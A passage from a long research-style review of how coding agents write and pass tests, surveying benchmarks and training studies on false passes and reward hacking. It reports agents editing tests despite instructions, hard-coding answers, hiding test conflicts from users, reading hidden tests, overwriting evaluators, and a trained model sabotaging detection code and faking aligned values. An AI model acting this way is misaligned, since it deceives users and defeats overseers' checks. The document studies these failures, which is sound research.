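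Misreading the specification was one of the main causes of failure. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages that failed even though the agent's tests had covered every listed requirement and passed. None of these stages followed an earlier failure. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of them, and a missed case or incomplete feature for another 24.3%. In a sample of 60, the first failed expectation was stated outright in the specification in 34 stages, implied there in 12, and implied only by the existing code in 14. Most of these requirements were therefore available in writing, but the agents had misunderstood or overlooked them.

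Agents can also copy an error from code they are reading. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a written requirement and a program, and asked for checks that would accept any program meeting the requirement and reject any that broke it. They told the agents to follow the requirement, not the program. They ran each of 100 tasks twice, once with a correct program and once with a faulty one. The table gives the percentage of tasks, first with the correct program and then with the faulty one.

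| Agent's model | Checks reject the faulty program | Checks reject the correct program | Checks judge every program rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83 → 78 | 4 → 29 | 65 → 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66 → 33 | 4 → 31 | 52 → 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70 → 67 | 15 → 41 | 52 → 28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75 → 44 | 0 → 12 | 68 → 39 |

When their checks rejected the faulty program, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded that the checks were wrong, and they often accepted the fault. The other two agents concluded that the program was wrong, but they rejected the correct version more often because they had copied incidental details into their checks. Zhong and colleagues used only faults that the project's original tests had missed, so the faults were hard to catch. The agents had not written the faulty programs, so the experiment shows how existing code can mislead a tester but does not measure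 how often agents repeat their own misreadings.

Sion and April found no shared misreadings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web services, five times each, from ten precisely worded requirements per service. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. But the tests the model wrote for itself caught, on average, only 85.1% of the 46 faults that the researchers planted in versions of the services. The same model, starting without the builder's conversation or tests, caught 95.4%.

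Using a different model as the tester doesn't guarantee independent errors. GPT-5.5 caught 85.1% in the same experiment, no more than the builder's own tests, though it may simply be a weaker tester. People who work separately also make the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the reasons. A separate tester's results may therefore be closer to the middle row of the table of 1,000 requests than to the top one.

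### What agents' tests catch

A test for a bug should fail on the faulty code and pass after the fix. *REAgent* (2026) applied this standard to tests that language models had written for reported issues, and also required tests of existing behaviour to keep passing. Only 13% of the tests from a simple prompt were correct. A more elaborate method that first worked out the requirements averaged between 23% and 46%, and its tests improved with more iterations.

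In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents had to write a complete test suite for each of 165 applications from a detailed specification, without seeing the program. The researchers then ran the tests on altered copies of each application, 74 on average, each of which broke a single requirement.

| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Planted faults caught |
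|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% |

Nearly all the tests were valid, but they missed at least about half the faults. One program had to search every file the user listed, and its altered copy ignored the second file. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the search with only one file, so it missed the fault. Another altered copy produced a script for the wrong command-line program. Claude Opus 5 requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned some commands, so its test passed.

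Not knowing the right answer was a small part of the problem. When Egashira and colleagues also let GPT-5.6 Sol run the correct program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults it caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. It could look up the expected result for any input but still didn't try the inputs that would have exposed the faults it missed. The faults were also harder to catch than most, because the researchers favoured those that only one of the application's existing tests detected.

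A test can also pass because it never uses the real code. Programmers often replace a database or payment service with a stand-in, which makes tests faster and more predictable. But if a test replaced `refund` itself with a stand-in that always returned "needs approval", the test would pass no matter what the real function did. A stand-in can mislead even when it replaces only a neighbouring component, as in Django's flush test.

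*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.2 million changes that people and agents made to 2,168 projects in 2025. Among changes that touched tests, 36% of those made by agents and 26% of the rest added a stand-in. Hora and Robbes counted stand-ins of every kind, so their figures don't show how often a stand-in replaced the component under test. They also didn't measure whether tests with stand-ins caught fewer faults.

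### Writing the tests first

Advocates of writing tests or examples before the code reply that this forces people to say what they want. Before the agent starts, someone in finance could write:

```python
def test_limit_applies_to_whole_order():
    assert refund(paid=2000, refunded=400, amount=300) == "needs approval"
```

Whoever fills in the expected result has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to the whole order. Code based on the agent's misreading then fails the test.

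Several experiments support parts of this reply. *SWT-Bench* (2024) kept only patches that passed a test the agent had written and the original code had failed. This doubled precision, the share of the remaining patches that were correct. The filter may have worked better than the agents' own tests in FeatureArc because a test that passes before the change can't show that the change did anything. But even when a test fails first, the agent may have misread the requirement in the same way in both the test and the code. For example, the agent's 900-euro test fails on the original refund function and passes on the version that applies the limit to each payment.

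More detailed requirements also lead to better tests. When Egashira and colleagues replaced the detailed specifications for 30 of their applications with the developers' own documentation, the share of planted faults that GPT-5.6 Sol caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%. The faults came from the detailed specifications, so many of them probably broke rules missing from the documentation. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the effect of leaving requirements unwritten. However, the detailed specifications drew on extensive test suites, which a new project does not have.

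Writing tests before seeing the code can also reveal ambiguities. Sion and April's tester, working from the specification alone, raised at least one open question in 91% of its runs. The researchers had deliberately left some points open, such as whether a payment could have an empty reference number. The tester often asked about the reference number, but the question never came up in the builder's own tests.

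AI models wrote the tests in all these experiments, so the experiments don't measure how much it helps when people write the tests first. A person who knows the business could add rules that no model can find in the files, but only the rules they think to mention. Sion and April's testers never asked whether an administrator should be able to read every user's documents. The shop's staff could write a dozen careful examples of ordinary refunds and still forget about the manager.

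## Agents that keep working until the tests pass

An agent can run the visible tests any number of times. When one fails, the agent reads the error message, changes the code and tries again, often stopping only when every test passes. Human programmers work this way too, and the feedback helps them fix mistakes. But a pass is weaker evidence of good code when the agent or programmer kept trying until the tests passed. Repeated attempts give wrong code more chances to pass, and error messages show the agent what the tests expect, so it can fit the code to those cases.

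### More attempts at the hard tasks

Suppose an agent has 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. Each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct on an easy task and a 5% chance on a hard one. Correct code always passes the tests, and wrong code passes 10% of the time. Each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

| | Correct code accepted | Wrong code accepted | Share of accepted code that is correct |
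|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, one attempt each | 900 | 10 | 99% |
| Hard tasks, one attempt each | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| **All tasks, one attempt each** | **950** | **105** | **90%** |
| Easy tasks, retried until they pass | 989 | 11 | 99% |
| Hard tasks, retried until they pass | 345 | 655 | 34% |
| **All tasks, retried until they pass** | **1,334** | **666** | **67%** |

Both halves of the table use the same test suite and the same f, the chance that incorrect code passes. A pass on a hard task is as reliable on the seventh attempt as on the first. The overall figure falls because the mix of accepted work changes. After one attempt each, 855 of the hard tasks fail the tests, so hard tasks make up only 14% of accepted work. With retries they make up half, and the code accepted for them is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

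The number of attempts therefore helps predict whether the code is correct. Across the 2,000 tasks, code that passes on the first attempt is correct 90% of the time, compared with 60% for code that passes on the second and 39% on the third. The rate falls because an agent that has already failed twice is probably working on a hard task. A maintainer who receives only the finished patch and its test results doesn't know how many attempts the agent made.

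If the agent can't do a task at all, every pass is false. If each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, the agent has an 88% chance of getting at least one pass in 20 independent attempts.

Retrying also produces 384 more correct programs in this example, along with 561 more wrong ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how hard it is to find the wrong ones afterwards. Real attempts are not fully independent. An agent that makes the same mistake each time will keep failing a test that catches it, so extra attempts would add fewer passing programs, both correct and wrong, than in this example.

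*Inference Scaling FLaws*, an earlier study, found this kind of limit on short programming problems. According to the summary in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025), when a system keeps generating code until some of it passes the visible tests, the benefit of extra attempts is limited because some code that passes those tests fails others.

### Fitting the code to the error messages

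Most agents don't start afresh after a failure. Suppose someone adds a test to the calendar function's suite, expecting 28 days in February 2100. The function returns 29, so the test fails. The agent reads the message and changes the leap-year condition:

```python
if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0:
    return 29
```

All four tests now pass, and the function is right for 2100 and 2200. But it gives 28 days for February 2000, which the old version got right. The agent applied a plausible rule and stopped when the tests passed. It could also have made an exception for 2100 alone, which would pass too but leave 2200 wrong. Either way, the new test exposes the original fault but then passes while the code is still faulty.

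Feedback of this kind can raise f itself. If f on each attempt in the example rose from 10% to 50%, only 10% of the code that eventually passed on hard tasks would be correct, and 52% of all accepted code would be. Feedback also helps the agent find correct solutions, but to offset this rise in f and keep the figure for hard tasks at 34%, it would have to raise the chance of a correct attempt from 5% to about 21%.

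Ahmed and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a patch and, separately, a test based on the bug report for each of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. In 229 cases the patch passed this test at once, but 50 of those patches (21.8%) failed the benchmark's own tests. In the other 220 cases, the model received the error logs and had up to 15 rounds to revise the patch or the test. Another 22 patches then passed, but 14 of them (63.6%) failed the benchmark's tests. With GPT-4o, the failure rate was 33.0% for patches that passed at once and 59.1% for those that passed after revision.

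These numbers are small, and the models are old. The comparison also mixes the two effects, because the 220 issues that failed at first were probably harder than the rest. Still, the revisions achieved little. Of Claude's eight good results, one patch had already passed the benchmark's tests before revision, and revision broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five issues.

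Hiding the test did not solve the problem. When Claude learned only whether its patch had passed, 8 of its 14 new passes were false. Ahmed and colleagues also gave the model the benchmark's own tests to work towards. Only 13 of the 223 patches that passed those tests broke other tests. That is encouraging, but the experiment had no independent tests of the fix left, so it could not detect patches that fitted the benchmark's tests too closely.

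An agent's freedom to choose its own steps may also matter. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compared SWE-agent, which decides what to do next, with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence. It reports that 17% to 26% of SWE-agent's patches passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the real tests, against 4% to 5% for Agentless. The two systems differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that repeated revision caused the difference.

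### Tests of single features and tests that combine them

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in May, has agents build entire programs, a much larger task than fixing a bug. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). An agent receives a specification, some starter code and a visible test suite, which it can run as often as its budget allows.

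The visible tests each exercise one feature. In a database task, one test might select rows, another might join two tables, and another might group the results. The held-out tests combine these features, as a real query would. The specification tells the agent to expect such combinations, and the reference program passes both suites. The benchmark's main measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

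gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The researchers call this the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

The study included about 2,000 trials with three coding tools: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored on average about 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones.

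Gaps were larger for longer programs. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. On that trend, if the worst tenth of runs on a 5,000-line program had gaps of at least 20 points, the worst tenth on a 50,000-line program would have gaps of at least 47. But the fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

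The larger programs also had fewer tests per line. The shortest tasks average about 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or roughly one test per 100 lines. The longest average about 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one per 840. Some of the growth may therefore come from testing large programs less thoroughly, and it might be smaller in a project that adds tests as it grows.

Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the held-out tests, while their visible scores were almost the same as those of weaker models. The researchers measured strength by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in general knowledge, which is a poor measure of programming ability. When they examined individual programs, they also sorted models by SWE-bench score, and again the weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions.

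The gap did not close as the agents worked longer. Each agent ran inside one of three search procedures, which determine which version of the program to improve next. One, AIDE, explores several branches and builds on the version with the highest visible score. The other two refine a single line of versions, and one of these keeps the best version so far. Under all three, the typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

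An earlier study by the same team, included with the paper, found a clearer trend in 43 tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics processors. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure but not in realistic use rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Because the study measured speed, it supports the general pattern but not any particular rate of false passes.

The most extreme case in SpecBench came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Codex produced a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE's search kept the version with stored answers because it scored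 higher on the visible tests.

### Gaming or failure to integrate

Such cases were rare. Zhao and colleagues examined the generated programs by hand and found that far more of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns that a join had added. That program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. The researchers write that this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

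A gap like this can appear even when the agent doesn't try to exploit the tests. Suppose every feature passes its own test but works in only 90% of other situations. If the failures are independent, a held-out test that combines four features will pass about 66% of the time, a gap of 34 points. Combining features is harder than building them one at a time, for people as well as for agents.

The paper also evaluates a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. Nobody had developed the compiler against SpecBench, so its code could not have been written to game SpecBench's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of those tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all of its failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, which the test suite used to develop it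 never checked for.

The researchers also added combined tests to the visible suite. In the database task, this cut the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agent could integrate the features once the visible tests checked for it. In the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed, perhaps because the agents could not do the work.

SpecBench's gap is therefore better evidence of how much a visible pass rate overstates a program's quality than of how often agents game their tests. A program that scores 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones is a serious false pass, whatever the cause. Even for this purpose, the gap has to be read alongside the scores, because a program that fails every test in both suites has a gap of zero. Measuring how much of the gap comes from working towards the visible tests would require a comparison with agents that never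 saw them.

The researchers work for Weco AI, and several of them also developed AIDE, so they had an interest in showing that search procedures matter. However, the compiler example does little to make their own procedure look good.

### Tasks that nobody can complete honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming more directly. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and alters the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, one test has a wrong expected value, such as 32 days in January, as a test of the calendar function might have. In the "conflicting" version, the suite has two requirements that the same code cannot both meet.

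The instructions tell the agent to follow the description, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. A correct program can't pass, so the chance of a correct pass, used in the earlier example, is zero here. The researchers therefore count every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that gave the required answer only under the test's conditions. More capable models generally cheated more often, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. These opposite trends are another sign that the two benchmarks measure different things.

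When agents could submit repeatedly and learn which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the unaltered SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%. That trade-off might be worthwhile for a project with few faulty tests.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the wording of the instructions could matter more than the model. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of cases when merely instructed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but in 1% when instructed to stop and explain any faulty test. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a formal way to stop and ask for human help cut its cheating rate from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

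Newer models still differ widely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to implement the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Cheated | Cheating attempts whose report clearly explained the conflict |
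|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not applicable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | not applicable |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The last column matters to whoever receives the work. Kimi K3 usually told the user that a test was wrong and that it had written the code to pass it anyway, so the user could fix the problem. Gemini 3.6 Flash also wrote code to pass the wrong test, but never clearly explained the conflict. A user who looked only at the test results would see that both models had passed every test.

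Pressure may add to the problem. The three models that cheated in the main experiment did so at a rate of 68% with no pressure and 86% when told that they had failed repeatedly and been criticised for it. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the overall effect of pressure was not statistically significant after they corrected for running several tests.

Then they added a sentence telling agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave any test that contradicted it failing, and that they could report the conflict. No model cheated in 280 attempts. The original instructions had given one goal based on the specification and another based on the tests, without ranking them. Five of the seven models had often chosen the tests, which is closer to handling an ambiguous request badly than to disobeying a clear one.

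Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, isolated the effect of making tests the condition for acceptance. On problems with one faulty test, 4 of 68 agents cheated when the instructions didn't mention acceptance, and 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents that could also see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted nearly always cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 was again the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see such a cheat.

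Impossible tasks are an imperfect measure of dishonesty. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that contradictory tests can lead an agent to make a repair and disclose it, and that an obviously impossible task can leave it unsure what the user wants. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found that real tests often require things that the description leaves out, so an agent that trusts the tests over the description will sometimes be right.

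Their own benchmark uses tasks that appear possible and gives the agent a chance to cheat. In the software tasks, looking for the existing fix counts as cheating. GPT-6 Sol did this in none of them, but its cheating rate across the benchmark's ten categories was 72%, so a model's behavior when given one kind of opportunity to cheat is weak evidence of how it will behave when given another. Kimi K3 looked for the existing fix in 53% of the software tasks.

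These experiments show what some agents do when honest work won't pass the tests. An agent stuck on a hard task with sound tests is in the same situation. But the rates don't measure how many ordinary patches are false passes, because most projects have few tests that contradict the request, and an agent that can do the work honestly has less reason to cheat.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

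Gaming can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons at a 50% success rate. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a prohibited method. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In some attempts, the model found ways to learn about hidden tests or expected answers.

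The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) if the tasks it cheated on are left out.

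Each way of scoring the cheating attempts depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes it would not have solved those tasks, so this may underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Excluding them assumes those tasks were no harder than similar ones, which is doubtful if models cheat more when honest work fails. Excluding them also left METR with no results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

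METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Other benchmark results and the long-term trend led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense for someone deciding whether to accept the model's work, because that person needs the task done as requested. But any cheating that METR missed would still count as success, even in the lowest estimate.

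Detecting cheating is also unreliable. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to read the records of agents that had cheated on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, the models recognised 42% to 65% of the cases. Some agents had described their code as necessary for compatibility with older versions, and the reviewing model accepted this explanation. In *ProgramBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs, nine AI judges looked for cheating by agents with internet access. By majority vote, they flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks attempted by the three stronger models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. But the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks.

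## Models trained with test results as the reward

An agent that retries until the tests pass changes only the code for one task. Developers also use test results to train models through reinforcement learning, rewarding a model when its code passes the tests. This training affects the code the model writes on every later task.

### From a test result to a changed model

An early and well-documented case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Its coding problems included 17,000 from programming competitions and 8,000 bug fixes based on real GitHub issues. Training on a problem goes roughly as follows:

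1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, 16 in DeepSeek's case.
2. A computer runs each program on a set of predefined tests.
3. The result becomes a reward. In the simplest version, a program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any.
4. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
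5. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that answers with a positive advantage become likelier and answers with a negative one become less likely.

DeepSeek trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by repeating this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. The questions also covered mathematics and logic. The model's score on a mathematics competition that DeepSeek used to track progress rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

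Developers now train agents in much the same way. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chip company Nvidia, describes a stage in which an agent resolves software issues like those in SWE-bench. It can take up to 200 turns on each one, reading files, editing them and running commands. Each training step uses 1,024 attempts, 64 at each of 16 issues. The rewards depend on whether the code compiles and passes its unit tests, so no person has to read the attempts.

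### Equal rewards for unequal programs

Suppose a model is learning to write the calendar function, and its reward depends on the three tests for January, April and February 2024. Two of its versions differ only in the leap-year condition:

```python
# Version A
if year % 4 == 0:
    return 29

# Version B
if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0):
    return 29
```

Version A gets most century years wrong and version B is correct, but both pass the three tests and earn a reward of 1. Suppose the model writes eight programs: four like version A, two like version B, and two that return 30 for every month. The table shows the advantage of each program with the three tests, and then after adding a fourth test that expects 28 days in February 2100.

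| Program | Number written | Advantage with three tests | Advantage with four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B, correct | 2 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Version A, wrong in most century years | 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Returns 30 for every month | 2 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

With three tests, the faulty version earns the same reward as the correct one, so training makes both more likely. Suppose training eventually removes the programs that return 30 and leaves the other two versions in the same proportion. The model then improves by much less than its pass rate suggests. The pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the share of correct programs rises only from 25% to 33%, and the share of false passes rises from 50% to 67%.

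After that, the model learns nothing more from this problem, because when all eight programs pass, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Developers therefore often remove tasks that a model always passes or always fails, as *SWE-Universe* (2026) did before training Alibaba's Qwen models on real software projects.

Better tests would correct the century-year error but would not help with the shop's delivery charges, because repeating the charges and storing them in a table earn the same reward under any test of the output. Training improves a quality like maintainability only if that quality helps the model pass the tests. Tidy code might help on a long task where the agent has to build on its own earlier work. Speed affects the reward directly if the tests have a time limit.

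### Training on weak tests

Several teams have studied how much harm weak tests do by training models on tests of different quality and then measuring the results with other tests.

*CodeContests+* (2025) replaced the tests in a large collection of competition problems. The original tests for more than 4,000 problems had rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. The researchers then trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the old tests and with the new ones. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the score from 95.8% to 96.5% on easy problems, from 78.6% to 81.2% on medium ones and from 32.9% to 34.0% on hard ones. These gains are modest for such a large improvement in the tests. Since many of the old tests had rejected most correct submissions, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing false passes.

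Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested false passes more directly. He trained two copies of a small model on the same 250 short Python problems for 400 steps, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. He based one copy's rewards on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's on about 105 generated tests per problem from the EvalPlus project. He then scored both copies on new problems, using the larger kind of test suite.

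The copy trained on the larger suite finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead, and the upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points. The other copy was hardly worse, but the small suite had inflated its training score by 8.4 points. Zhang also checked all 2,821 cases in which a program passed the small suite but failed the larger one. About 48% of those programs were wrong, and the rest failed because of peculiarities of the tests.

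The share of false passes did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. Training seems to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests. But Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained briefly on short problems, so the result may not hold for a large agent trained for longer.

In a larger experiment, Chen, Yang and colleagues (*AceReason-Nemotron*, 2025) added problems with weak tests to the training set of a stronger model, and its accuracy on independent tests dropped suddenly partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to use slow methods that the weak tests allowed. When they instead added problems whose tests might reject correct code, the model stopped improving early. Both experiments added new problems as well as worse tests, so the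 tests may not explain the whole effect.

### Random errors and blind spots

Training can tolerate considerable random error in test results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed test results while training an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, there was a fixed chance that the results for the whole group of answers would be reversed, with passes counted as fails and fails as passes. Without errors, training raised the model's score from 0.487 to about 0.890. With results reversed 20% of the time, the final score was within one percentage point of that. It was about two points lower at 30% and substantially lower at 40%. The measurements were not precise enough to rule out somewhat larger losses.

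Reversing the results reverses the advantages, so at an error rate of 20% the model moves in the right direction four times for each time it moves in the wrong one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors with a quantity called J. In the notation used earlier, where s is the chance that correct code passes and f the chance that incorrect code passes,

J = s − f

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports an analysis predicting that a model learns as long as J is positive, and learns faster the larger J is. The analysis also predicts that the model learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. In an experiment with J at 0.3, false passes did more damage than false fails. The trained model solved 14.6% of problems when most errors were false passes and 16.0% when most were false fails, compared with 20.8% when there were no errors.

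The suite in the first worked example has a J of 0.65, which should be enough for a model to learn from. But if "correct" means secure, functional tests have a J of only 0.11, based on the results of the Last Secure Code Benchmark. The formula is a rough guide here because the errors are not random, but it suggests that a model will learn very little about security from functional tests.

Real test suites mostly make the same errors each time, as the three calendar tests do, so the errors don't average out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied errors of this kind by adding them to a checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, a model trained with an accurate checker solved 85.6% of the problems. When the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the trigger "python", the model learned to produce the trigger and solved 0.6%. When the checker accepted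 such answers only half the time, the model did not exploit the error and learned almost normally.

One likely reason this model collapsed and Zhang's did not is that the word "python" worked on every problem, so each reward strengthened the same habit. A bug that gets past three tests of a calendar function doesn't help the model pass tests of a sorting function. In the largest group of false passes that Zhang examined, all 55 programs were different. A weak test suite is probably most dangerous in training when a single trick works on many tasks.

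A model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems legitimately. Models can also learn to cheat from examples. In another experiment, six models were first trained on records of earlier attempts, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed.

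Weak tests are also common in the tasks that developers use to train agents. Rajan (2026), whose audit Zhang cites, examined tasks from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of them would accept at least one wrong patch. The share of rewarded patches that are wrong may be lower, because a model may never write a wrong patch that the tests would accept.

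Most of the evidence comes from short problems and Qwen models, and Gupta and Joshi concluded in October 2026 that nobody had yet studied how errors in checking affect the training of agents. However, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the *Arctic-SWE* project (2026) strengthened the tests in three collections of agent tasks and trained better models as a result.

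Adding tests can also make the reward worse. In one problem from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), the new tests caught an incorrect program that had passed before, but their inputs were so large that most correct programs ran out of time. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that partial credit reduces this kind of damage. If one of 40 tests is invalid, an all-or-nothing reward gives every correct program zero, while a reward based on the share of tests passed gives it 39/40. But a program that fails only a valid test of century years would get the same 39/40, so partial credit also reduces the penalty for serious mistakes.

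### Anthropic's study of learned cheating

A model that learns to exploit tests may also behave differently outside programming. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They took a model that had not yet had safety training and taught it about ways to exploit tests, through either specially written documents or instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training programme, chosen because they were open to these exploits. One exploit ended the program with exit code 0 before any test could fail, much like the patches that had got past GenProg's scripts.

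The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, only partly solved the problem. The model then behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Three other measures were effective:

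- preventing the model from cheating in the first place
- using a wider variety of situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on the tests, but the bad behaviour mostly did not spread. The researchers attribute this to the model no longer associating cheating with being a badly behaved system. The technique protects against the wider harm but does not improve the code.

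The study shows that such effects are possible in real training tasks, but not how often they occur, because the researchers taught the model the exploits and chose tasks vulnerable to them. The result may also not apply to ordinary false passes. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in his experiment looked like honest attempts and involved no cheating. Rewarding the century-year bug teaches a model a mistake about the calendar, but there is little reason to expect it to teach dishonesty.

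Finished models vary widely in how often they exploit the way they are graded. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluation of 13 leading models on tasks in which agents use software tools and a script grades the result. Exploitation rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across the models. Closing the loopholes reduced exploitation from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate, so the models had not needed to cheat to do well, at least in that evaluation.

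### Do easily checked qualities improve fastest?

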